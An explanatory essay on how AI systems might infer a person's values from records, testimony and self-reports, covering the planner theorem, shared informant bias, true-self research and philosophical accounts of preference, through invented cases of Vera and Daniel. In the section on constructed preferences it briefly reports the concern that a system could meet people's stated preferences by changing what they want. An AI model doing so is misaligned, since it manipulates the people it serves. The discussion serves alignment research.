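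|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1.5 |
| Benefits afterwards | +30 | +1 |
| Value of joining, judged in advance | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan if later rewards count in full | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

Both reward functions give her the same preferences, with the same strength, at both moments, so even her occasional lapses would look identical. But they differ on what would have been best for her.

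Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation for noisy versions of all three kinds of person in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. In nearly all such tasks, whatever the person's true reward function, another one would produce exactly the same behaviour but have a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the person's discounting from one step to the next already matches the exponential kind. The theorem doesn't establish how often a real system would settle on the wrong reward function, but it does show that no amount of data about people's weaknesses of will would reveal what they would choose without them.

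### What gets round the theorem

People infer each other's wants from behaviour all the time, which might seem to refute Armstrong and Mindermann. In experiments reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, participants watched other people make choices and judged what those people liked. A model that inferred preferences from choices predicted the participants' judgments, and the participants didn't expect the others to choose perfectly.

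Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to humans too, so people must share assumptions about how others think that don't come from observation alone. These assumptions rule out some of the planners that the theorem allows. If Vera's brother knows from being human that people seldom do what they least want, he can dismiss the anti-rational planner. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed many of the same assumptions, along with biases such as the tendency to overrate self-direction.

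But shared assumptions can be wrong, and they vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even friends and relatives, who share a common psychology with the person they are rating, agree only moderately with that person's own ratings of their values.

Observing someone in varied situations can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity, such as whether Vera valued her mother's company only when her mother was awake. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that, under certain conditions, seeing the same person behave optimally in two sufficiently different environments determines their reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when a false reward function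 differs from the true one by some potential shaping in each environment, even if the shaping isn't the same in both, because the false function then still fits the behaviour.

Observing Vera in a wider variety of situations doesn't get around the planner theorem, which already assumes that the system knows what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who stays in a hand. She may want the money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and think he has the better cards because he seems confident. Her behaviour in other games would normally show which explanation is right, but only because we assume that she wants much the same things from one game to the next and reasons in a recognisably human way.

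The remaining option is to make such assumptions openly and keep them modest. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* because they define what counts as a mistake, which observation can't establish. A few of these assumptions would rule out the worst candidates. Assuming that people usually get what they want in small, familiar choices rules out the anti-rational planner, and assuming that people want something rules out the built-in planner. The theorem's conclusion then no longer applies, because its premise is that the system assumes nothing but simplicity.

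A few broad rules won't be enough, however. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can combine absurd explanations, for example by treating Vera as perfectly rational in half of her life and as having no wants in the other half. The assumptions have to cover where people go wrong and how badly, and small errors in them can sometimes lead to large errors about what the person wants.

A system could learn those details from examples instead. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on behaviour paired with the reward functions behind it, so that it learns to infer reward functions directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data this does as well as any method could, provided the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations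 as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

This escapes the theorem because someone has supplied the right answers for the training examples. Researchers wrote the robots' reward functions themselves, but nobody has the right answers for people, so developers use a stand-in. Chiron, for instance, pairs people's writing with their questionnaire scores. This builds into the training data the normative assumption that people describe themselves correctly.

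The system can best work out why Vera visits her mother on Sundays by combining modest assumptions with evidence from varied situations. Suppose a broken leg kept her at home for two months, and she went back to her mother's on the first Sunday she could walk. If the system assumes that people tend to drop habits they regret once something interrupts them, her return is good evidence against a regretted habit, but not against duty or fear of blame. A diary entry about how much she had missed her mother would help rule those out, if the system also assumes that she meant what she wrote.

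## Does adding other people's testimony make values identifiable?

Vera's brother says she visited their mother out of love. If he is right, he has answered a question that her behaviour alone couldn't settle, so it matters how he knows.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything we can compute from a source of evidence is at least as ambiguous as the source. Suppose the brother had only ever watched Vera. If love and duty would have led her to behave in exactly the same way, he would have formed the same impression in either case, and we couldn't use his report to tell love from duty. He may still be useful, because he saw a great deal that her records leave out. But under the planner theorem, any reward function can fit any behaviour, and he can resolve that ambiguity only through what Vera told him or his own assumptions about why daughters visit their mothers.

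Two sources can narrow the possible explanations more than either does alone. If Vera's routine fits love, duty or fear of blame, and a remark she made to her aunt fits only love or regret, then only love fits both. We can rule out the other explanations with certainty only if neither source is mistaken. People's reports contain mistakes, so we need a model of how those mistakes combine.

### A model of testimony

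Classical psychometrics, as McCrae and Mõttus explain in *A New Psychometrics* (2019), treated a personality score as the trait plus random error. If testimony worked like that, a system could average enough informants and the errors would cancel out. A more realistic model has to include errors that informants share:

report = value + shared bias + individual error + noise

Suppose several people rate how important tradition is to Vera. Their shared bias might come from a stereotype of elderly nurses. Individual error is specific to one informant, such as her brother projecting his own love of tradition onto her. Noise is the part of his answer that would change if someone asked him again next week.

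The size of each part is its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, across many people whom informants describe. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up. Let the value have a variance of 1 and the shared bias 0.3, with 0.7 for individual error and noise together. These numbers are invented. One informant's ratings then have a variance of 2, of which half comes from the value, and they correlate with the value at 1/√2, or 0.71. For the average of *k* informants,

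correlation with the value = 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.3 + 0.7/*k*)

More informants shrink the 0.7 but leave the 0.3 untouched.

| Informants | Correlation with the value | What a system that ignored shared bias would calculate | Equivalent number of independent informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 1 | 3.3 |

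The last column uses an idea from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that sources with related errors give only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Here, everyone who ever met Vera would together give little more information than three independent witnesses. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not useful, because each new one soon adds almost nothing.

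Real informants agree less than these invented ones, whose ratings correlate at 0.65. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis in which two family members' ratings of the same relative correlated at between 0.25 (agreeableness) and 0.45 (extraversion). For the model's correlation to fall to 0.36, near the middle of that range, individual error and noise would have to rise from 0.7 to about 2.3. Two informants' combined ratings would then correlate with the value at 0.64, and removing the shared bias completely would raise this only to 0.68. So shared bias is a fairly small part of the problem for Vera's system, which has only two informants. It would matter more if the system added twenty informants to make up for individual errors, because the ceiling of 0.88 would still apply.

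### Why informants can't expose a bias they all share

A system can't measure the informants' shared bias, and so correct for it, by studying how much they agree, because their agreement reflects both the value and the shared bias. The same agreement would arise if the value had a variance of 1.3 and there were no shared bias.

| Variance of the value | Variance of the shared bias | Correlation between two informants | Best guess for Vera if all informants together place her 1.3 points above average |
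|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.3 points above average |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 point above average |
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.65 | Average |

In the last case, the informants know nothing about anyone's values and repeat the same stereotypes, yet they agree with one another exactly as well as before. Reports from a thousand informants would establish very precisely that the two variances add up to 1.3, but not how large each one is. The variance of the value is therefore not identifiable, in the formal sense, from their reports.

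Even a system that knew the right division couldn't work out Vera's own value exactly. Unlimited testimony would determine only her reputation, which is her value plus any bias people share about her. If the variance is 1 for values and 0.3 for shared bias, her value would typically lie about half a point above or below the best guess.

### Adding a source with different errors

A self-report can separate the value from the shared bias if its errors are independent of the informants' errors. Vera can no longer fill in a questionnaire, but the system could estimate the two variances from people who can, and assume the same variances apply to her.

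Suppose that people's self-reports are exactly as accurate as one informant's report, with a variance of 1 from the value and 1 from unrelated error. A self-report and an informant's report then share only the value, so they correlate at 0.50, while two informants' reports still correlate at 0.65. Multiplying the difference of 0.15 by each report's total variance of 2 recovers the 0.3 of variance that comes from the informants' shared bias.

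Such a self-report also improves the guess about each person. With four informants, the guess has a correlation of 0.82 with the value. Adding a fifth informant raises this to 0.83, while adding an optimally weighted self-report raises it to 0.87, almost as high as an unlimited number of informants would. If the errors in Vera's diary are separate from the informants' errors, a few clear entries about tradition may help more than tracking down the rest of the ward.

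The calculation assumes that people use the rating scale in the same way when they describe themselves as when they describe others. Suppose instead that people exaggerate their own differences from the average by 30%. Their self-reports will then vary together with informants' reports just as much as informants' reports vary with each other, and the shared bias will seem to be zero. A third source can correct this. Let *covariance* mean a correlation multiplied by the spreads of both measures, so that it keeps the units in which people answered. If the errors in self-reports, records and testimony are all unrelated, then

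variance of the value = covariance of self-report and testimony × covariance of record and testimony ÷ covariance of self-report and record

For example, the record might be how much people spend on keeping up family customs, scaled so that it rises by half a point for each point of the value. The three covariances would be 1.3, 0.5 and 0.65, and the formula would correctly give 1.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.65 = 1. The exaggeration cancels out because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

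Real data show how much the result depends on that third source. For emotional stability, the meta-analysis found that two family members' ratings correlated at 0.37. Connelly and Ones's average correlation between self-reports and a family member's ratings was higher, at 0.43. This doesn't rule out a bias that only the family shares, because the estimate of that bias depends on how much of the variance in self-reports is error. If half is error, the model gives a shared bias of zero. If a third is error, the shared bias has a third as much variance as emotional stability, and if none is, the two have equal variance. We can't determine which is right from the two correlations alone.

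### A story that everyone repeats

All of this fails if the person shares the informants' mistake. Suppose that when Vera was nine, her parents decided not to bake the Easter bread and she cried all morning. The family has called her the traditional one ever since. Her brother believes it, her colleague heard it from him, and Vera, who grew up hearing it, wrote it in her diary as a fact about herself.

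Her self-report now contains the same bias as everyone else's account of her. If other families have stories like this too, self-reports and testimony will correlate at 0.65, as informants' accounts do with one another, and the system will estimate a shared bias of zero. If people only half believe their family's stories, it will estimate 0.15 instead of 0.3, so it will detect some of the error but still give the testimony too much weight.

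People seem to accept what they hear about others. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, 309 Dutch people recorded 5,284 occasions over ten days when they told or heard gossip. Those who heard it overwhelmingly believed it and changed their opinion of the person accordingly. Because the gossip was about other people, the study doesn't show how readily people accept stories about themselves.

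Even twenty years of diary entries wouldn't remove a stable bias in how a person describes themselves. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, point out that repeating a measurement removes only the errors that change from one occasion to the next. Self-esteem is fairly stable and affects most of what people say about themselves, so an average of many self-descriptions may come to reflect self-esteem more than anything else. Similarly, averaging many accounts from relatives wouldn't remove errors that come from a story the family keeps repeating.

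To detect that the story about Vera loving the family customs is wrong, the system needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about her. It might look at what she did when no relative was there to expect anything of her, such as during the Easters she spent abroad. Even her behaviour can reflect her relatives' beliefs, because if they thought she was traditional, they would have given her the recipes and asked her to host. And if she came to love the customs because everyone said she did, the story became true.

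### Comparing several values at once

Informants can expose part of a shared bias if they answer more than one kind of question. Leising and colleagues divide an observer's attitude into a general tendency to like people, a particular liking for this person, and the liking that nearly everyone feels for this person. Averaging across observers removes most of the first two but leaves the third. That shared liking may even account for all the reliability of a highly reliable average.

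They suggest having the same observers describe the same people in words that refer to the same behaviour without praise or blame. Vera's brother and colleague might agree that she "honoured her heritage" but disagree about whether she cooked the same dishes every year. Their agreement would then come partly from their both being fond of her. Martin Bäckström and colleagues have shown that neutral wording is practical. When they worded personality questions more neutrally, answers about different traits correlated much less with each other, and later work found no significant loss in how well the answers predicted other things.

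Psychologists have a more general version of this strategy. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and correlating every result with every other. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Agreement between two relatives who fill in the same questionnaire is closer to reliability. A measure of tradition passes their main tests if it correlates with a measure of tradition that uses a different method, and correlates less with measures of other values, including those that use the same method.

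Suppose the invented informants rate both tradition and kindness, the two values are unrelated, and the shared bias is a halo that raises both ratings equally. One informant's rating of tradition will then correlate at 0.15 with another's rating of kindness, entirely because of the halo. Subtracting this from the 0.65 correlation between their ratings of tradition leaves 0.50, the share of the variance in those ratings that comes from the value itself.

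But if tradition and kindness really are correlated, some or all of the 0.15 reflects that correlation, and subtracting it removes real information along with bias. Values that are neighbours on Schwartz's circle are correlated. The method also misses any bias that affects only one value, such as the bias from the story of the Easter bread. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers can perhaps hope only for "relative validity", meaning evidence that a measure reflects its trait beyond what the methods share.

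A 1934 study of schoolchildren shows why researchers need more than agreement among raters. Classmates' ratings of honesty had a reliability of 0.80. They correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty as measured by a word-association test. The word test was very noisy, with a reliability of 0.38. Correcting for noise in both measures raises the 0.12 to about 0.22, still far too low for the ratings and the test to be measures of much the same thing.

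The best data Campbell and Fiske could find came from 124 trainee psychologists, who were rated by themselves, by the three teammates they had lived with for six days, and by staff. For assertiveness, the teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings and at 0.71 with the staff's ratings. But the staff had seen the other ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske presumed that this influenced the staff only a little, because the staff had so much other evidence, yet they gave most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings, which it couldn't have affected. If one of its witnesses has already read another's account, Vera's system should likewise give most weight to comparisons between accounts that couldn't have influenced each other.

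Statisticians have since tried to estimate the effects of traits and methods directly. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard model often fails to produce a usable answer, even on simulated data built to suit it, and that experts don't agree on a replacement. It also warns against treating everything specific to a method as error. A trait that only Vera's colleagues saw in her may reflect a real difference between how she was at work and at home.

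### Trait, reputation and identity

Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly built a model around that last possibility. Their *trait-reputation-identity model*, which Neuroscience News' *New Personality Model Sets Up How We See Ourselves* describes, divides ratings according to who shares them. The *trait* is what a person and the informants agree on, *identity* is what only the person believes, and *reputation* is what the informants agree on but the person doesn't. As equations,

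self-report = trait + identity + noise

informant's report = trait + reputation + that informant's own view + noise

Wihler, Blickle and colleagues explain in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* (2022) that the model assumes these parts are uncorrelated. This assumption lets researchers estimate them by the same subtraction as before. In the invented example with independent self-reports, the trait has a variance of 1 and the reputation has a variance of 0.3.

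The names are a little misleading, because the model sorts opinions by who holds them, not by whether they are true. If Vera repeated her family's story about her, the story counts as part of the trait, whether or not it's true. If everyone could see that she liked to be in charge but she never admitted it, that counts as reputation, even though it's true. A commitment she told nobody about counts as identity, and so does any illusion she had about herself.

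Evidence from workplaces confirms that reputation contains more than bias. *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance* (Connelly, McAbee and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to 422 cadets at a South Korean military academy. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, reputation was the main predictor of every outcome, including job performance and grades. Identity was mostly unrelated to the outcomes. Wihler and colleagues counted 20 comparisons and found that reputation was related to outcomes in 13 of them, and the trait in only four. Some of the outcomes were other people's ratings of the cadets, which could reflect the same shared opinions, but grades should depend less on those opinions. If a system removed everything that Vera's informants agreed on but she didn't agree with, it would probably lose some of its best information about how she behaved.

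It might also discard information about what she valued, but this is less clear. Wihler and colleagues describe a study of people's motivation to use workplace politics for their own ends, which is closer to a value than conscientiousness is. The shared trait was related to career success, but reputation and identity weren't. Pringle and colleagues' study of moral character comes closest to testing the question. After controlling for positivity and for a habit of agreeing with every statement, it still found that people whose informants thought them more moral than they thought themselves placed less value on loyalty to their group. Reputation can therefore carry some information about values, though this particular link is surprising.

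The division can also be unstable. Wihler and colleagues had 118 German employees and two coworkers of each rate the employee's conscientiousness. The shared trait accounted for between 9% and 16% of the variation in each part of the self-reports, but between 26% and 78% in the coworkers' reports, leaving almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The trait in the model was, in effect, the coworkers' joint opinion. In the same data, the part of employees' views of their own conscientiousness that coworkers didn't share correlated at 0.58 with the corresponding part of their views of their job performance. A person's errors about herself evidently carry over from one self-report to another, so Vera's diary and a letter in which she describes herself aren't independent either.

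*What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?* (Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) examined what kind of content falls into each part, using two samples with a total of 1,142 people and about 3,000 informants. People and informants agreed most about visible behaviour, such as yelling at people, and also about emotions, such as often feeling blue. Identity consisted more of thoughts and other things that are hard to see, such as believing oneself better than others. The content of reputations differed between the two samples. Wiedenroth says in European Journal of Personality's *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth* that very few of the questions were mainly about what people want. This greatly limits how far the results can be applied to values.

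### What each source can fix

Private and discreditable values are hard to recover for different reasons. Closeness helps informants most with traits that are hard to see, but Connelly and Ones found that it helps only slightly with traits that are flattering or embarrassing to have. Among the trainee psychologists, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.43 for talkativeness and −0.07 for self-centredness. A close friend may know about Vera's secret doubts about her faith but be no help in determining whether she enjoyed having power over junior nurses.

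The absolute strength of a value is a separate problem, because variances and correlations can't show whether ratings are too high overall. In *Multimethod latent class analysis*, for example, people and their peers agreed well about who was more conscientious, but the peers put people in the top category about 1.27 times as often as the people themselves did. An error of this kind wouldn't affect Vera's position relative to other people, but it could reverse the order of her own values if informants overrated tradition and not kindness.

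In the table below, plain text marks study findings and proven results, mostly about traits or treatment choices rather than values. Italics mark claims that follow only from the measurement model or the reasoning above.

| Part of a person's values | Records | Testimony | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities acted on in public, such as keeping family customs | Show what the person did. *Fix the priority only with assumptions about how they chose.* | Agrees moderately with self-reports. *Fixes the priority plus any shared bias.* | *Separates the priority from the shared bias if its errors are independent.* |
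| Private commitments, such as a secret loss of faith | *Fix nothing unless the person acted on them or wrote about them.* | Misses much of what people think but don't show. | Contains views that informants don't share. *Often the only source, so nothing can check it.* |
| Discreditable aims, such as power over others | *Can reveal them if the person acted on them when nobody was watching.* | Improves only slightly with closeness. *Can't separate a real aim from a dislike that everyone shares.* | *Weak, because the person has a reason to leave them out.* |
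| Trade-offs never faced | Support worse predictions about new situations than about current beliefs. *Fix nothing without assumptions about which values apply.* | Relatives predicted 68% of treatment choices correctly. *Fixes nothing the person didn't say or show.* | Patients' stated wishes often change. *Gives a forecast, which the real situation might overturn.* |
| Reasons behind acts | Can't fix them without assumptions about how the person chose. | Can't fix them if informants only watched. *Can pass on what the person told them.* | *Can separate reasons that lead to the same behaviour, if the person knew them and was honest.* |
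| Absolute strength, as against rank order | Choices alone leave the zero point open. *Lapses can show how much one option mattered compared with another.* | Can be right about the order of people and wrong about the level. | *Gives a level, but on a scale that only the person understood.* |

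## When the sources disagree, whose version counts as the person's values?

Sources can disagree about a person's values without any of them being wrong. Measurement models can miss this because they treat every source as a more or less accurate report of one underlying value. Suppose a retired engineer named Daniel always said that his family came first, but his calendar shows thirty years of late meetings, his diary is mostly about bridges, and his children remember him missing most of their birthdays. Daniel may have meant what he said, even though he put work first.

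Daniel now has advanced dementia, and an AI system manages his savings. His old firm wants him to fund an apprenticeship in his name, but the same money would pay for his children and grandchildren to visit him every month. Even a record of everything he ever said, thought and did wouldn't settle which to fund, because the system would still have to decide which parts of the record his values depend on.

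### What he said

On the simplest view, Daniel's values are the ones he sincerely claims. The argument for this is that when Daniel says he puts his family first, he commits himself to a standard as well as describing himself. If he then misses a birthday, he has fallen short of that standard, which he could only do if he held it. When his secretary says the same thing, she is only describing him, and his calendar could show that she is wrong. Philosophers call the special weight of a person's own statements about their values *first-person authority*.

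People can deceive themselves about their values. A man who would be ashamed of putting work first has a strong motive to believe that he doesn't, so he may sincerely deny it and still be wrong. To check for this, the system would have to compare his account with other evidence, which means it could no longer treat his account as final.

People's stated priorities are also abstract. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they wanted from AI answers, such as being "factual and informative", with what they rewarded when they rated the answers. How well the two matched depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. Someone who says they want factual answers may reward the ones that seem factual to them, but their stated priority may still reveal little about which concrete features they will reward. Daniel's "family first" may be abstract in the same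 way. If he meant providing for his family, the late meetings were how he did it, and he and his children disagree about what the phrase means rather than about what he cared about.

### What he did

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose, which they call *revealed preference*. This approach is appealing because choosing one thing means giving up another. Daniel gave up thousands of evenings at home to stay at the office, but he could say that his family came first without giving up anything.

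People can also find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. An AI that had seen only a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, compared with 71% for an AI that had only the written instructions. Seeing two earlier choices was enough for the AI to predict as well as it did from the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices did, so the information could be put into words, but people struggled to do so.

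This result is weaker evidence for relying on behaviour than it seems, because Ellis and Huang scored both AIs on how well they predicted further behaviour. The AI that learned from people's choices had its biggest advantage among those who often showed a well-known inconsistency. Such a person might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30, although the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. If these people would call that a mistake on reflection, the AI may have scored better partly by copying their mistakes.

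Revealed preference defines what a person prefers as what they choose, so it cannot account for weakness of will. If Daniel resolved every January to be home by six and gave up every February, it would imply that he preferred to break his resolution and had not failed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists several repairs that economists and philosophers have tried, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or correcting preferences for known biases. Each repair needs a standard from outside the choices to identify which ones were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies that such a standard is needed.

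Many choices also have little to do with values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) looks at the reasons people gave for preferring one AI answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of their comments explicitly mentioned agreement with their values, and general quality mattered far more. Daniel may likewise have gone to some of his late meetings only because he had a mortgage and a demanding boss.

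### What he endorsed on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to take both words and deeds seriously. A Pomona College course page quotes his 1971 example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. The addict can say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The wanton lacks *second-order volitions*, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you.

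On this account, Daniel's values depend on which desire he wanted to win. If he stayed late and hated himself for it, he valued his family but was weak-willed. If he would have been ashamed to leave early, he valued his work, regardless of what he said at weddings. The system can therefore look in his diary for regrets, resolutions and apologies.

But it isn't obvious why the reflective part of a person should be the real one. Reflection can repeat what a person's parents or church taught them. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe a man called Jim, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, who lives in a racist society and agrees with its views. He sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, acts on the feeling, and wishes he could stop. By Frankfurt's test, Jim values discrimination and is too weak to live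 up to it. Many readers will feel that his better impulses are at least as much his own as his racist views.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises another possibility, that a desire can be truly ours because of its role in our life or its relation to our other desires, even if we never freely adopted it. Daniel may have got his friends, his reading and his idea of a good day from engineering. Engineering could then be one of his values even if he disowned it every January.

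### What he would want if he knew more

Daniel may have worked late because he believed that his children hardly noticed. If he was wrong, an AI that copied his choice would repeat his mistake. Several philosophers look instead to what a person would want if they were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what this idealized version of them would want the actual person to want. Michael Smith gave a similar account of what people have reason to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Earp and colleagues use the same idea when they want a predictor to recommend a drip for a patient who would refuse it only out of fear of needles.

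But there may be no single improved Daniel. Full information about fatherhood presumably includes what it is like to spend years at home with small children, and living through that changes people. Depending on which came first, he might find office work unfulfilling after years at home, or find home dull after building his best bridge. These two versions of him could know the same facts and still want different things.

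In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as only a partial solution, because learning explains only some changes in what people want. Other changes come from drift, a deliberate decision to live differently, or adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them on that basis.

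Even one fully informed person may be unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. You might find neither better, yet not be indifferent. If you were indifferent, adding ten dollars to one option would make you prefer it, and it obviously wouldn't.

These problems matter less where all the plausible improved versions of a person agree. Any version of Daniel would surely want to know that his daughter was ill. The apprenticeship and the visits are harder, and nobody can observe an improved Daniel to check. A system that constructed one would probably fill the gaps with default assumptions about a good life, just as digital twins tend to fall back on defaults for much simpler questions.

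### When asking creates the answer

All the views so far assume that Daniel's preferences existed before anyone asked about them. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarises two decades of research that casts doubt on this. People often rank the same options differently when the question is put in a different but equivalent way, and Slovic asks in what sense preferences then exist.

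*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives several examples of people's answers changing with how or when they are asked. People may choose A over B in a direct comparison but score B higher on a numerical scale. They respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". According to work by John Zaller that the paper cites, people answer political questions from whichever of their various considerations are salient at the time. Daniel could have honestly said at his daughter's wedding that family was everything, and at his retirement dinner that work had been his life.

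If answers form this way, a system that asks questions helps produce the preferences it records. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that satisfying people's expressed preferences is then a poor test of success, because a system could pass by changing what people want. The man in Yun and colleagues' study who began to agree with an AI's explanation of his values is a small example.

But people don't make up all their preferences on the spot. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences which had shifted while people were making a decision returned to their earlier level within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. They take this as evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, but it also suggests that people had something more lasting to return to. Ratings of broad values are fairly stable over years. The idea that people construct their preferences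 is therefore most convincing for specific and unfamiliar options, such as the medical treatments patients often change their minds about, and much less convincing for whether Daniel cared about his children at all.

### The self that witnesses approve of

Daniel's children might tell the system, "He was always at work, but deep down he was a family man." Experiments on how people identify someone's "true self" give a reason to distrust such testimony, even though it looks like the right kind if values are what a person endorses on reflection.

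Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see another person's true self in whatever they themselves approve of. In one experiment, some participants read about a man who felt distaste for gay people but had concluded on reflection that homosexuality was acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but had concluded that it was wrong. Liberals tended to count the man's belief as part of his true self only in the first story, and conservatives only in the second. People who identified the true self with reflection would have counted the belief in both stories, and people who identified it with feeling would have counted it in neither.

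The same thing happens when researchers ask directly about values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave 54 students either the story of Jim or a reversed version, in which he believes in equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate. The students rated whether Jim valued what he was drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when he was drawn to equality and 6.63 when he was drawn to discrimination, although in both stories he wished the urge would go away. The sample was small, but the result matched that of an earlier study.

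Even whether people call an act weak-willed depends on whether they approve of it. In another of their experiments, 139 adults read about a professional killer or robber who acted against his own decision. They mostly disagreed that he had been weak if he had decided to carry on but then quit (2.74 on a nine-point scale, where 9 was strong agreement). They agreed much more if he had decided to quit but then carried on (5.73). A witness who calls Daniel's late evenings a weakness may therefore mean little more than that he should have gone home.

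The main findings have replicated well. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's experiments with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, for instance as parents, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by others, or from neither. They attributed 68% of the good changes and 54% of the bad ones to the true self. This effect was smaller than in the original study and reversed in a story about a boss, where participants more often attributed the bad change to the true self.

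The political effect was much larger than in the original. Participants rated how far a change, such as an atheist becoming religious, showed the emergence of something that had always been deep within the person:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal views | Changes towards conservative views |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the experiment in which belief and feeling conflict, so the result closest to Daniel's case has less support than the others.

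This differs from ordinary projection, because Lee and Feldman began their stories by telling participants that the person was "different from you in almost every way". People can apparently accept that someone lives by different values and still believe that, deep down, the person shares their own values.

Testimony about what someone really wanted is therefore likely to be biased towards what the witness approves of. Most people think a father should put his children before his job, so Daniel's children, neighbours and colleagues could all call him a family man at heart, whether or not he was one. Choosing more cynical witnesses wouldn't remove this shared bias. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues) found the same tendency in people with a low opinion of humanity, and to a similar degree in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

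Witnesses who disagree about what is good are likely to misjudge a person's values in different ways. If Vera had private doubts about her faith, her traditional brother might call them a passing phase, while an atheist colleague might say they showed who she really was.

These experiments used short stories about strangers. Daniel's children may be less biased because they have decades of memories of him. The stories also had no correct answers, but liberals and conservatives gave conflicting accounts of the same people, and they can't both have been right. There is also much less reason to suspect bias in what witnesses say Daniel did. His children remember the missed birthdays even though they would probably like to think better of him, which makes that memory more credible.

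### Why a ranking isn't enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from treating preferences as the basic thing an AI should learn. A preference can mean that a person tends to choose one option, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. Daniel tended to choose work but judged family better, and we don't know which he liked more. A system that records only "prefers work" or "prefers family" omits which meaning applies, and it needs that information.

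It has also lost his reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, so a system can't extend the preferences to new options in ways a person would endorse unless it knows what they came from. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. *Evaluate:* The person judges the options separately by each value. The apprenticeship passes on Daniel's craft, and the visits bring him closer to his children.
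2. *Commensurate:* The person weighs these judgments against each other as the situation requires. Sometimes this produces no overall ranking.
3. *Decide:* The person acts on whatever ranking results.

On this account, Daniel's words and his calendar could both be accurate. "My family comes first" may express how highly he rated family life in the first stage. The calendar shows only the result of the third stage, after deadlines, money and habit had also influenced him.

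The proposal doesn't make reasons easier to observe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's decisions alone may reveal too little about their reasons, and hope that language models can supply some of the meaning people attach to words like "helpful". They also accept that simple preference rankings are good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries.

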